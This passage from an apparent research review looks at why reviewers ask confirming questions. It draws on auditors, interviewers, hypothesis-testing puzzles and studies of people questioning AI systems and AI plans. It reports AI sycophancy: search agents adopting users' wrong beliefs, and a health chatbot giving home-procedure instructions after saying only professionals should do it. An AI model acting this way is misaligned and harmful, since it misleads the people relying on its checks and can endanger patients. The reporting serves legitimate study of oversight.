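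British inspectors have reached similar conclusions. The FRC's *Audit Firm Culture Report* identifies ineffective challenge of managers as a key contributor in more than 80% of the audits that needed more than minor improvements. The figure excludes audits that inspectors considered good, so it doesn't show how common ineffective challenge is in those audits or in audits overall.

To find out what stops auditors from raising doubts, the FRC commissioned 21 focus groups with 120 auditors and interviews with 21 partners at seven large firms. Participants described shortages of time and staff, and a fear that challenging managers would delay the audit. Hierarchies sometimes kept junior auditors from raising doubts with their seniors, and many juniors couldn't see how good work affected their pay or promotion. These are auditors' opinions about the causes, and nobody measured how much each one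 mattered.

Budget and client pressures could still help explain why auditors look better in some experiments than in inspections. Choosing a disconfirming item takes very little effort in an experiment, but following up the same item in a real audit might take a day, put the auditor over budget and annoy the client. Brewster and his co-authors note that an auditor who wants to stay within budget or keep the client happy may persuade herself that an explanation is reasonable without finding evidence for it.

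The hospital manager faces the same temptation. She may know that she would learn more from the error log than from another answer by the head of computing. But if the log takes two days to assemble and the move is on Saturday, she may decide that his explanation is enough.

### Job interviewers who like the applicant

Auditors are supposed to be suspicious, but a reviewer may start out hoping to approve the proposal. The closest field evidence on reviewers like this comes from job interviews. Dougherty, Turban and Callender (1994), in *Confirming First Impressions in the Employment Interview*, studied three interviewers at a company. The interviewers formed first impressions of applicants from application forms and test scores, then audiotaped the interviews. Coders analysed 79 of the recordings.

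When an interviewer had a good first impression of an applicant, she was warmer, told the applicant more about the job, did more to sell the company and gathered less information. Applicants had better rapport with some interviewers than with others, and their behaviour was related to how much positive regard the interviewer showed them.

A reviewer who favours a plan could drift in the same way from questioning it to helping with it. The hospital manager might offer extra clerks for the Sunday, suggest how to present the move to the nurses and explain which directors to speak to first. This would help if the plan were sound, but it would use up the hour she had set aside for questioning the plan.

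The interviewers may have had good reasons for what they did. A company has to attract good applicants as well as identify them, so an interviewer who sees an excellent test score might spend more of the conversation recruiting. She might also need less information because she already has the score. Even if recordings show that interviewers asked for less information, we can't tell from them whether the missing information would have changed a decision.

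Three interviewers is also a very small sample, however many interviews they conducted. They differed significantly in how much they tried to confirm their impressions, so another three might have given quite different results. But the differences suggest that interviewers don't have to go easy on applicants they like.

A larger study, *Correlational tests of predictions from a process model of the interview* (Phillips and Dipboye, 1989), found no sign that interviewers spent less time questioning the applicants they favoured. It surveyed managers and the applicants they had met in 164 interviews. Managers' impressions before the interview did not predict how much time applicants said the managers had spent questioning them. Both results could be right, because applicants may misremember the time, and an interviewer can spend just as long asking questions that reveal less.

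Phillips and Dipboye did find a bias in how managers explained applicants' performance. Managers with a favourable first impression were more likely to credit a good performance to the applicant's qualifications and to blame a poor one on outside circumstances. A reviewer who reasons this way can ask excellent questions and still learn little from the answers. For example, if the head of computing tells her that the trial run crashed twice, she may blame a temporary network problem.

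First impressions are often partly right, which makes it hard to tell how much they distort interviews. In *Initial evaluations in the interview* (2010), candidates who made a better impression during the opening small talk later received higher ratings from the interviewer (correlation 0.42) and more internship offers (correlation 0.22). But the same impression also helped predict how they did with a separate interviewer. The first interviewer may have noticed real ability, or the candidates may have been charming enough to impress both.

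Having someone judge the answers without seeing the small talk is one way to separate these explanations. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which expert reviewers watched videos of only the formal questions. Their scores differed from the interviewers', and the interviewers' first impressions explained part of the difference. The effect was strongest for the first few answers and then faded. This looks like bias, although the experts may also have missed useful information in the small talk.

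None of these field studies varied the interviewer's goal. *When interviewers desire to confirm negative expectations* (1998) did so in an experiment with simulated job interviews, in which interviewers expected some applicants to be weak. Interviewers who aimed to be accurate gathered information from these applicants more thoroughly, which reduced the effect of their expectations. Those who aimed to confirm their expectations asked such applicants relatively few questions, and the applicants performed relatively poorly.

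The interviewers who aimed to confirm their expectations were also warmer towards these applicants, apparently to hide what they were doing. With few questions and a friendly interviewer, the applicants greatly overestimated how well they had done. Dougherty's interviewers, by contrast, were warm towards applicants they liked, so warmth is a poor guide to what an interviewer thinks.

The experiment shows that changing an interviewer's aim can change how many questions she asks, and a reviewer's aim may matter in the same way. But the experiment concerned unfavourable expectations, so we can't conclude from it that a reviewer who hopes to approve a plan would also ask fewer questions.

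### Training, penalties and the auditor's role

Comparing auditors with interviewers suggests three reasons auditors might ask harder questions: they learn to, they suffer if they miss an error, and their job is to doubt the person answering.

Classroom teaching doesn't seem to be enough. Das notes that his students had studied professional scepticism and going-concern assessments, yet they still tended to choose confirming evidence. On-the-job training may do more, and the FRC considers coaching during real audits the most effective way to teach auditors to challenge managers. But senior auditors have more responsibility as well as more practice, so comparing them with juniors can't separate the effects of the two.

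Suppose the hospital manager is penalized F for approving a flawed plan and D for rejecting a sound one. She should approve only if the chance that the plan is sound is greater than F/(F + D). This threshold is 50% if the penalties are equal and about 83% if F is five times D.

The table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which she starts out 70% confident that the plan is sound. After "Was it tested?", a good answer raises her confidence to 72% and a bad one lowers it to 44%. After "Which tests failed?", the figures are 86% and 40%.

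| Cost of approving a flawed plan, compared with rejecting a sound one | Chance needed to approve | Decision if she asks nothing | Could "Was it tested?" change her decision? | Could "Which tests failed?" change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half as much | 33% | Approve | No | No |
| The same | 50% | Approve | Yes, if the answer is bad | Yes, if the answer is bad |
| Five times as much | 83% | Reject | No | Yes, if the answer is good |

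In the bottom row, even a good answer to the easy question wouldn't justify approval, so she has to ask the harder one if she wants to approve the plan. In the top row, she would approve the plan whatever she heard, so neither question is worth asking. A penalty can therefore lead someone to ask harder questions even if they have no special talent for scepticism.

A sensible person would respond to a penalty this way, but that doesn't prove that auditors do. The best test would be to give similar auditors the same case and vary only the penalty for missing an error. Neither Das nor O'Reilly and colleagues did this. In practice, auditors also face penalties for investigating thoroughly, which can use up time and money and lose them the client's goodwill. This may be why some accept weak explanations even though they are liable for the result.

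The auditor's role probably matters as well. O'Reilly's participants trusted good news less when it came from the financial officer, whose claims they had to check, than when it came from a partner. Job interviewers, by contrast, must attract applicants as well as assess them. Many reviewers are in a similar position to interviewers, especially if they will benefit from the plan or have to work with the proposer afterwards.

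On this evidence, penalties are the most likely explanation for auditors' interest in bad news, and auditors' role helps explain whose good news they doubt, though both conclusions are tentative. Inspectors keep finding auditors who face penalties and have an official duty to be sceptical but still accept what managers tell them, so neither guarantees hard questions.

If the board blames the hospital manager for every failure of the old system, but would blame the head of computing if the move went wrong, her own interests put her in the top row of the table, although the patients' interests would put her in the bottom row.

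## Studies of people questioning AI systems and reviewing AI plans

Reviewers can question an AI system for as long as they want, whereas an auditor has limited time with a finance director. If questioning exposes mistakes, people who can question an AI system should catch more of its errors than people who can only read its output. Two experiments come close to testing this, although their systems advised on single decisions or estimates instead of proposing plans.

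### Loan decisions with and without a conversation

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI, methods that show how a system reached its answer.) Each person judged ten applications, each listing eleven facts such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan. They first decided alone, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their decision. The system was right 70% of the time.

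The groups differed in how they could examine a recommendation. One group got no explanation. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and a third got the same five through a scripted chat, where they picked questions from buttons. A fourth used a version of that chat that kept returning to the three facts that had mattered most in the person's own first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant running on GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since superseded.

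He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the scripted chats and the dashboard, although their abstract says conversation can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Their only objective measure of understanding compared the facts people relied on with the facts that drove the system's recommendation. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than all the other groups with explanations.

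The clearer result is about *overreliance*, or accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. The first two columns of figures in the table come from He and colleagues. The last two follow from each group's average accuracy and agreement with the system, assuming that exactly seven of the ten recommendations were right.

| What people could use | Final decisions that agreed with the system | Kept a right answer when the system was wrong | Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 3 | Right recommendations rejected, out of 7 |
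| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 74% | 57% | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 23% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Scripted chat about their own reasons | 85% | 26% | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 11% | 0.20 | 0.90 |

People who could explore explanations gave up right answers far more often than people who had no explanations. The GPT-4 group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group, but people using the scripted chats didn't clearly differ from the dashboard group. So the evidence that conversation makes overreliance worse comes only from the GPT-4 group, which the researchers added as a follow-up to their preregistered comparisons.

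The last two columns suggest that overreliance is only part of the problem. People without explanations rejected 30% of the wrong recommendations, but also 24% of the right ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The GPT-4 group rejected about 7% of the wrong ones and 13% of the right ones. Explanations made people object less often without making their objections more accurate. No group's average accuracy reached the 70% it would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

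He et al. suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. They didn't test this directly, but people who thought they understood the system well also tended to overrely on it.

A simpler explanation is that the questions did little to distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. All five ready-made questions were about how the system reaches its predictions, such as which facts had mattered most to a recommendation and what smallest change to the application would reverse it. A strange reason will sometimes reveal a wrong recommendation, but the system can usually answer such questions as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. People in the GPT-4 group could have asked something harder, but they saw the same five questions as hints on every application.

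They also spent the most time on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for people without explanations. A hospital manager who spends her whole hour asking a planning system how it arrived at a weekend schedule could likewise learn more about the system's reasoning without becoming better able to tell whether the records will copy.

### Working with a system known to make mistakes

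People can correct an AI system in some conditions. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. Participants had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone could see the model's prediction and charts of how the weather, the time of day and other factors contributed to it. Half could also question a chat assistant running on an OpenAI model, while the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers about reading the charts.

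Participants practised on 16 cases, learning the true number after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without help or feedback, and answered multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

| | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in predictions (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
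| Right answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Right answers about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

Both groups beat the model, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. With about 21 people in each group, the chat could have helped or harmed moderately without the experiment detecting it. Kruschel and colleagues are therefore too confident in not expecting a much larger sample to change the result, which they base on the small differences they saw. Participants also made only modest use of either kind of help, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of offering people a conversation than about the effect of having one.

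The researchers based the fixed page partly on questions that people had commonly asked in earlier trials, so its readers benefited from other people's questions without having to think of them. A reviewer who has a good set of answered questions may gain little from a chat.

These participants corrected their system, while the people judging loans mostly didn't. One likely reason is that Kruschel and colleagues told participants beforehand that the model was imperfect, then chose practice cases so that it did badly on half of them. Participants could learn from these where it failed. They also knew from everyday life that strong winds put cyclists off, so they could reject a prediction that demand would rise with the wind. The experiment can't separate the effects of feedback, charts and common sense, because every participant had all three.

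### What people ask health chatbots

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, studied the questions people chose to ask chatbots outside the laboratory. They extracted about 11,000 health conversations from two large public collections and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, to sort the users' 25,000 messages by type.

One type was the leading question about treatment, where a user might ask whether a particular drug would work for a condition instead of which drug would be best. Such questions made up about 23% of the messages in which users sought a treatment recommendation, and appeared in about a third of the conversations with any such message. A person who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 88.

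Many of the questions were also about inappropriate treatments. Two clinicians each read 75 of these messages, and one flagged 26 as asking about an inappropriate treatment while the other flagged 28. Both flagged 18 of the messages (24%), and only one flagged another 18, so the true share is uncertain. The inappropriate requests included questions about what dose to take of a herb or supplement that isn't an accepted treatment.

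Paruchuri and colleagues use "leading" loosely. "Will this drug work for my condition?" is a positive test because the hypothesis is in the question. It is a good question if the answerer will say no when the drug won't work. The hospital manager's question is of the same kind when she asks whether one weekend will be enough, instead of how long the move will take. The dosage questions are worse, because someone who asks how much of a herb to take has already assumed that taking it is sensible.

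Leading questions often came after a user had asked about treatment. In Burchell's live interviews, by contrast, questions became less one-sided as the conversation went on. The chat users may have formed a preference from the chatbot's first answers and then asked about it, though the researchers didn't test this. Fewer than 2% of the conversations contained disagreement or negative emotion from the user, but more than half ended after a single exchange, so those users never responded to an answer.

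Paruchuri and colleagues analysed mainly what users wrote, partly because some of the chatbots' answers were years old, so their data can't show how often users were misled because they asked a leading question. They do describe one user who wanted to perform a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then gave instructions.

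### How an agreeable answerer weakens a positive test

Paruchuri and colleagues were interested in these questions because they can trigger *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to side with what a user says or prefers even when the user is wrong. Sycophancy undermines the main defence of positive tests, which is that they can still expose a mistake. A manager who asks "Did the full trial run finish inside 48 hours?" may hope for a yes, but will usually get a no if the plan's schedule is unworkable. If the answerer says yes whatever happened in the trial, the question can't reveal the problem.

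Suppose the manager, still 70% sure that the weekend schedule is workable, asks an AI planner, "Did the full trial run finish inside 48 hours?" In some share of cases, the planner says yes whatever the result, because her wording shows that she hopes for a yes. In the rest, it reports the result correctly. The first row of the table repeats the earlier invented figures, which assume an answerer who always reports correctly.

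| Share of answers that are an automatic yes | Yes if workable | Yes if unworkable | Chance schedule is workable after a yes | Chance she hears a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 20% | 91% | 31% |
| A quarter | 92.5% | 40% | 84% | 23% |
| Half | 95% | 60% | 79% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |

A no should still lower the manager's estimate to about 23%. Agreeableness makes bad news rarer, though no less credible, and makes good news less informative. The manager can't tell what share of the answers are automatic. If half are and she takes a yes at face value, she will be 91% sure when she should be 79% sure. Asking more questions that reveal what she hopes to hear won't correct this.

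The head of computing also has reasons to say yes, but his depend on his own interests and stay the same whoever is asking, whereas a sycophantic system's answers vary with the person asking. A hopeful reviewer gets reassurance from it, while a suspicious one may get confirmation of a fault that doesn't exist. "What problems does it have?" worked best on Minson's iPod sellers, but it may work less well on an AI planner, because a system that goes along with the question's premise would name problems even in a sound plan.

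The manager can reduce the risk by not revealing which answer she hopes for. If she asks "How many hours did the full trial run take?" instead of the 48-hour question, she is requesting the same fact but giving the system less to agree with. Reading the trial's log herself would be better still.

### Search assistants that start from the user's belief

A reviewer might instead ask an AI assistant to check the plan for her. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the person asking mentions a wrong belief. They created 200 small collections of documents about invented people and works, so that models couldn't answer from memory. In each collection, three documents supported the right answer to a question and three supported a wrong one. The model could take up to eight actions, searching by keyword or opening documents, before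 it answered.

In one version, the user only asked who had written a work. In another, the user also named the wrong person as the author they believed was right, said they weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The table gives the results in percentage points for nine models. Xiao and Yu left out a tenth, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing. The last column shows how accuracy changed when the researchers kept the wrong belief in the question and added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering.

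| Model | Accuracy lost when the user mentioned a wrong belief | Drop in how often the model opened opposing evidence | Change in accuracy with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 32.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 1.0 | not tested |
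| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | not tested |

Six of the nine models became much less accurate, even though the user had expressed doubt and asked for a check. The other three showed no detectable effect. All nine are far newer than GPT-4, which the loan experiment used, though several already have successors. Being newer evidently isn't enough to prevent the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol was among the worst affected.

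The models made different errors. GPT-5.6 Luna included the wrong person's name in 14% of its searches when the user hadn't mentioned anyone, and in 79% when the user had. Searching for the suspected name is a positive test, but a poor one here because a keyword search for a name mostly returns documents that contain it. Xiao and Yu note that they can't tell whether the model favoured the user's answer or just repeated the user's words.

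GLM-5, by contrast, opened opposing evidence almost as often as before, but it still appears to have adopted the wrong answer in a quarter of the trials where it opened that evidence. For MiniMax M2.5, the figure was 45%. These models had the evidence they needed but gave it too little weight, much as a reviewer might ask good questions and then discount the answers.

Xiao and Yu tested the instruction to look for opposing evidence on six models, and it helped four of them. It had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy had not dropped in the first place. MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing documents but became less accurate. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points although it opened opposing documents about as often as before, so the instruction must have improved something besides access to evidence. Telling models to open at least one source for each candidate answer helped less. This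 raised accuracy by 21 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GLM-5, barely changed it for Qwen3-Next, and lowered it by 12.5 for MiniMax M2.5.

Xiao and Yu call these trials of instructions exploratory. Their documents were typically only 17 or 18 words long, and no people took part. They note that the models may have shown confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy, and that the experiment can't distinguish these. Whatever the cause, a reviewer's own leaning can spoil a check she has delegated. The manager would be safer typing "Which departments did the trial cover?" than "I think the trial covered every department, but can you check?"

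Confirmatory questions are tempting because they improve accuracy when the user's belief is correct, by 2 to 30.5 points depending on the model. But a reviewer who already knew that her belief was correct wouldn't need to check it.

Xiao and Yu also found that the order of search results mattered. Their search tool always returned the same three documents first, and they changed only whether the one supporting the wrong answer came before or after the one supporting the right answer. When the document supporting the wrong answer came before the other, nine of the ten models adopted that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence directly, order made a detectable difference to only one model. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but an assistant that receives the whole file may be less influenced by what the proposer put first.

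### Reviewing an AI system's plan before it acts

In the studies described so far, people or models checked answers. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined a task much closer to the manager's. An AI agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday job, such as booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model even older than GPT-4.

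Each of 248 people handled six jobs, of which the researchers had picked three with flawed plans and three with sound ones. About half the participants could edit the plans before the agent started, by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. The researchers also varied whether people could check and correct each action while the agent worked. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, and they could earn a small bonus for good plans and correct results.

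The two middle columns of the table describe the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. The last column gives the average plan quality, on a 1 to 5 scale, for people who could edit the plans. It shows a range where the two groups of editors differed.

| Job | Quality of the original plan | People who trusted it | Times it produced a correct result | Average quality when people could edit |
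| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, 86% of these people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one, so their approval was almost no help in telling whether a plan was sound. Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable, since it usually worked despite its flaws, but nine in ten people also trusted the currency plan, which never worked.

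Participants could have spotted the fault in the currency plan, because the tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action for each main step. The plan put both trades into a single step, so one of them never happened. When participants could edit the plan, the job succeeded 10% to 13% of the time, so roughly one person in nine must have repaired it well enough for it to work. Others may have repaired it, but the agent then made a mistake.

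Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, though one participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Average quality fell for all three sound plans and for the repair plan, and the credit card plan did not improve. These averages don't show whether a few people ruined a plan or many made it slightly worse. In either case, the reviewers were willing to intervene but bad at choosing where.

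He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because the plans were plausible and clearly structured, and covered most of what the job required. A newer model would probably avoid GPT-3.5-turbo's particular mistakes, so the experiment can't tell us how often today's plans are flawed. The findings about how people responded may be less outdated, because newer systems write at least as fluently, which would make the remaining faults no easier to see.

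The trip to Japan shows a limit of reviewing plans. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and the job almost always failed. Nobody could have found this fault by reading the plan. When people could check each action as it happened, the success rate rose from about 5% to more than 20%. A manager who approves a good plan for moving hospital records would do well to ask who will inspect the first batch on Saturday morning, before the rest are moved.

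Participants in this experiment could rewrite the plan but couldn't ask the planner about it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft studied a tool that allows both, a "plan mode" they built for an AI agent that makes spreadsheets. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer versions. In plan mode, the agent asks the user some questions, shows a plan of up to seven short steps, and waits for approval. The user can edit the plan directly, discuss it in the chat, or run only the first few steps to check the results.

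In the study, 24 participants each did one job in plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. The jobs were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations.

People preferred plan mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration, but their final spreadsheets were much the same. Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan at all. Fourteen praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two edited the plan directly. Most of them seem to have valued having control more than using it. This is a risk for any approval step, because the option to object can reassure people who never use it.

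Most of the useful questions came from the agent rather than the participants. The agent asked 99 questions during the study, and participants answered 88 of them directly. On average, participants stated about four requirements in reply to the agent's questions and fewer than one after reading its plan. Plan mode also reduced corrections to the finished spreadsheet, from 3.1 requirements per job to 1.3.

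The people who approved the plan quickly weren't necessarily careless. The agent had already asked about their wishes, so the plan may have needed few changes. A household budget also has no right answer, and Kumar and colleagues didn't plant any faults for people to find. Approving the plan quickly and looking at the result was sensible because little was at stake and the spreadsheet was easy to fix afterwards, but the hospital manager can't treat the drug allergies that way.

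None of these studies recorded the questions people asked an AI planner about its plan, sorted them by kind and matched them to the faults people found. The loan experiment let people ask questions, but about a recommendation rather than a plan. The plan-then-execute experiment used plans with known faults, but participants could only edit the plans, not ask about them. The spreadsheet study let people discuss a plan, but there were no known faults to judge the discussion against. A direct test would have some reviewers question the planner about a plan with known faults while others only read the same plan, then sort the questions and match them to the faults found. It would also need to measure beforehand how much each reviewer wanted to approve the plan, which none of these experiments did.

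## Tests of prompts and procedures meant to produce harder questions

Researchers have also tried to change what people ask, with remedies ranging from a one-line instruction to handing the questioning to someone else. A remedy may get the hospital manager to ask harder questions without helping her find more faults, because the head of computing may not know about them. She may also hear about a fault and approve the plan anyway. If a remedy only makes her more suspicious, she may reject more sound plans along with the flawed ones. Most experiments measured only what people asked or what they believed afterwards.

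### Telling people to prove themselves wrong

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers to look for evidence that a proposal won't work. Tweney and colleagues (1980) gave people similar instructions for Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which most people first guess a rule that is too narrow. People readily adopted a disconfirming strategy, but it didn't help them discover the rule more efficiently. Introducing disconfirmation only after people had built up a strong hypothesis from confirming evidence didn't help either. Teaching them to consider several hypotheses at every step made their performance worse.

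*A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984) reports that most earlier attempts to make people falsify their ideas had failed to improve their results. The one success came from groups working on a new kind of puzzle. The evidence has stayed mixed since. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reviews several of the studies and calls the results controversial.

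One reason for failure is that people can follow the instruction and still not think of the right test. In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2–4–4*, the hidden rule was any three different numbers, so only a set that repeats a number, such as 4 4 7, breaks it. People told to disconfirm their ideas tried more sets that conflicted with them, but they didn't do significantly better than others. Anyone who never repeated a number would hear "yes" every time. Similarly, the manager could spend her hour trying to prove the plan wrong without thinking of the pharmacy's separate database.

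An instruction can also fail to change what people ask. In a doctoral dissertation at Mississippi State University, *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, Carruth (2008) had 183 people answer questions about two imaginary worlds. In one, objects on a screen sometimes stopped moving particles, and the hypothesis amounted to "triangles stop particles". From pairs of possible experiments, participants chose the one they thought would test the hypothesis more effectively. Choosing a screen with a triangle over one without was a positive test.

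Carruth told some participants simply to test the hypothesis, others to confirm it and others to disconfirm it. Three more groups received information that should have made negative tests more attractive: that overlooking a case would have serious consequences, that the event happened regularly, or that another researcher had a different hypothesis.

After excluding 24 people who had failed simple comprehension questions, Carruth found that participants chose positive tests 87% of the time in one world and 86% in the other. Whether he had told them to test, confirm or disconfirm made no significant difference. Information about costs and frequency didn't help either, though he gave it only indirectly. For example, participants read that the event happened "regularly", not that it happened 67% of the time.

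People who knew of the rival hypothesis, which amounted to "black objects stop particles", kept their usual way of testing and applied it to both hypotheses. They chose positive tests of the original triangle hypothesis 75% of the time, compared with 92% among people told to confirm. But a screen with a black disc is a negative test of the triangle hypothesis and a positive test of the rival. When Carruth counted positive tests of either hypothesis, the groups no longer differed significantly.

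Carruth concludes that the benefits of considering alternatives are doubtful, but a rival hypothesis could help a reviewer ask hard questions without having to overcome a preference for positive tests. If someone gives the manager the rival hypothesis "the move will overrun the weekend", she could run a positive test of it by asking which steps took longer than planned in the trial. However, Carruth's participants never saw the results of the tests they chose, so his experiment can't show whether a rival hypothesis helps people find mistakes.

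Some evidence suggests that people try to disconfirm a hypothesis more readily when it isn't theirs. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, found that undergraduates consistently used a disconfirming strategy when they only had to assess hypotheses, but not when they also had to come up with them. This is encouraging for reviewers, who assess other people's plans. But Carruth's participants were also given their hypothesis, and they mostly chose positive tests. A manager who has wanted a new system for years may also think of the plan as partly hers.

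### Looking for two rules instead of one

Tweney and colleagues got many more people to find the rule by changing the puzzle slightly. They told people that there were two rules, Dax and Med, and that every set of three numbers fitted one or the other. Dax was Wason's rule, numbers in increasing order, and Med covered everything else.

The two-rule version is logically the same puzzle as the usual one, since "Med" just means "doesn't fit Dax". In the usual version, someone who tries 6 4 2 is told only that the set doesn't fit. In the two-rule version, she has found an example of Med and can try to work out what Med is. A positive test of her idea about Med is also a negative test of her idea about Dax. As in Carruth's experiment, people can then keep testing the way they prefer while examining more possibilities.

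A second rule doesn't help much if its example is poor. Branchini and colleagues describe experiments in which Gale and Ball gave people 2 4 6 as an example of Dax and varied the example of Med.

| Example of Med | People who solved the puzzle |
| --- | --- |
| 6 4 2 | about 75% |
| 9 8 1 | about 34% |
| 4 4 4 | about 20% |

The set 6 4 2 differs from 2 4 6 only in direction, which is what the rule depends on. The set 9 8 1 also descends, but it differs from 2 4 6 in other ways, and 4 4 4 draws attention to whether the numbers are equal.

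If the same holds for plans, the manager would learn most from a damaged record that closely resembles an undamaged one. Suppose two patients' records come from the same department and month, and only one lost its allergy information in the trial. She could then ask what was different about that record. A damaged scan from 1990 would differ from last year's typed records in so many ways that she would learn little from it about why typed records fail.

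Starting from a failure can help even without a second rule. Branchini and colleagues also report an experiment in which Rossi and others told some people that 2 4 6 broke the rule, which was numbers in decreasing order. These people tried almost twice as many sets before announcing a rule, and got more than four times as many "no" answers, as people given 2 4 6 as an example of an increasing rule. Over half of them got the rule right on their first announcement.

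Participants' questions weren't necessarily tougher. Many guessed a rule such as "increasing odd numbers" and tried 3, 5, 7, an ordinary positive test. It exposed the mistake because no increasing set fitted the hidden rule. Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts this result when no example fits both the hypothesis and the true rule.

In all of these puzzles, finding the right rule is a real measure of success, which few other tests of remedies have. But like Wason's original task, they are limited because nobody has a stake in the answers.

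### Thinking of the opposite

Branchini and colleagues tried a more specific prompt than "prove yourself wrong". One group listed the properties of 2 4 6, for example that the numbers are even and increasing. A second group also named the opposite of each property and used these opposites to make up new sets. A third group received no prompt.

The second group's success rate was nearly double, and they more often found the rule at the first attempt. They returned to the same hypothesis less often and were more aware that the direction of the numbers might matter, but they didn't try more sets. The comparison with the group that only listed properties matters because an earlier version of the experiment couldn't rule out that looking closely at 2 4 6 was enough.

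The manager could do the same with the trial run. If it took place on a quiet night, with every technician present and only last year's records, the opposites are a busy night, a missing technician and old records, and she can ask the head of computing about each. The method works only if someone first lists the right property, which is easier to do for three numbers than for a hospital.

The best-known study of prompts to consider the opposite is *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Its two experiments, with 150 participants in total, examined how people weigh new evidence about a social issue and how they test a hypothesis about somebody's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and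 unbiased as possible.

The comparison suggests that a hospital shouldn't expect much from a form that reminds reviewers to be objective, since most people probably think they already are. The manager may do better to ask whether she would call the trial a fair test if it had failed. If she would then complain that it covered too few departments, she should have the same complaint when it succeeds. But the experiments measured how one-sided people were, and a balanced set of questions can still be easy to answer.

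Considering the opposite also seems to help with numerical estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) gave experts in a real-world setting an *anchor*, a figure that tends to pull people's own estimates towards it. Listing arguments against the figure reduced its influence. Figures in a proposal, such as the claim that the move will take 46 hours, could also act as anchors. The manager might be less influenced by that figure if she first wrote down reasons it could be wrong, but this would improve her estimate only if the figure was in fact wrong.

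### Searching with one's own belief in the search box

The most extensive tests of prompts concern people looking things up. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered. They recruited 9,906 people and kept about 8,900 after excluding those who, for example, failed attention checks or entered irrelevant searches.

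In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, then wrote a search term to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated whether each term leaned towards one side. Only 9% to 34% of the terms did, depending on the topic, but people's terms tended to lean towards what they already believed (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24).

The link was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had written their term to confirm a belief, and excluding them barely changed the result. This figure ranged from 5% to 11% in the four studies that report it. Asking the manager whether she is looking for reassurance is therefore unlikely to reveal much, though people might also be reluctant to admit it.

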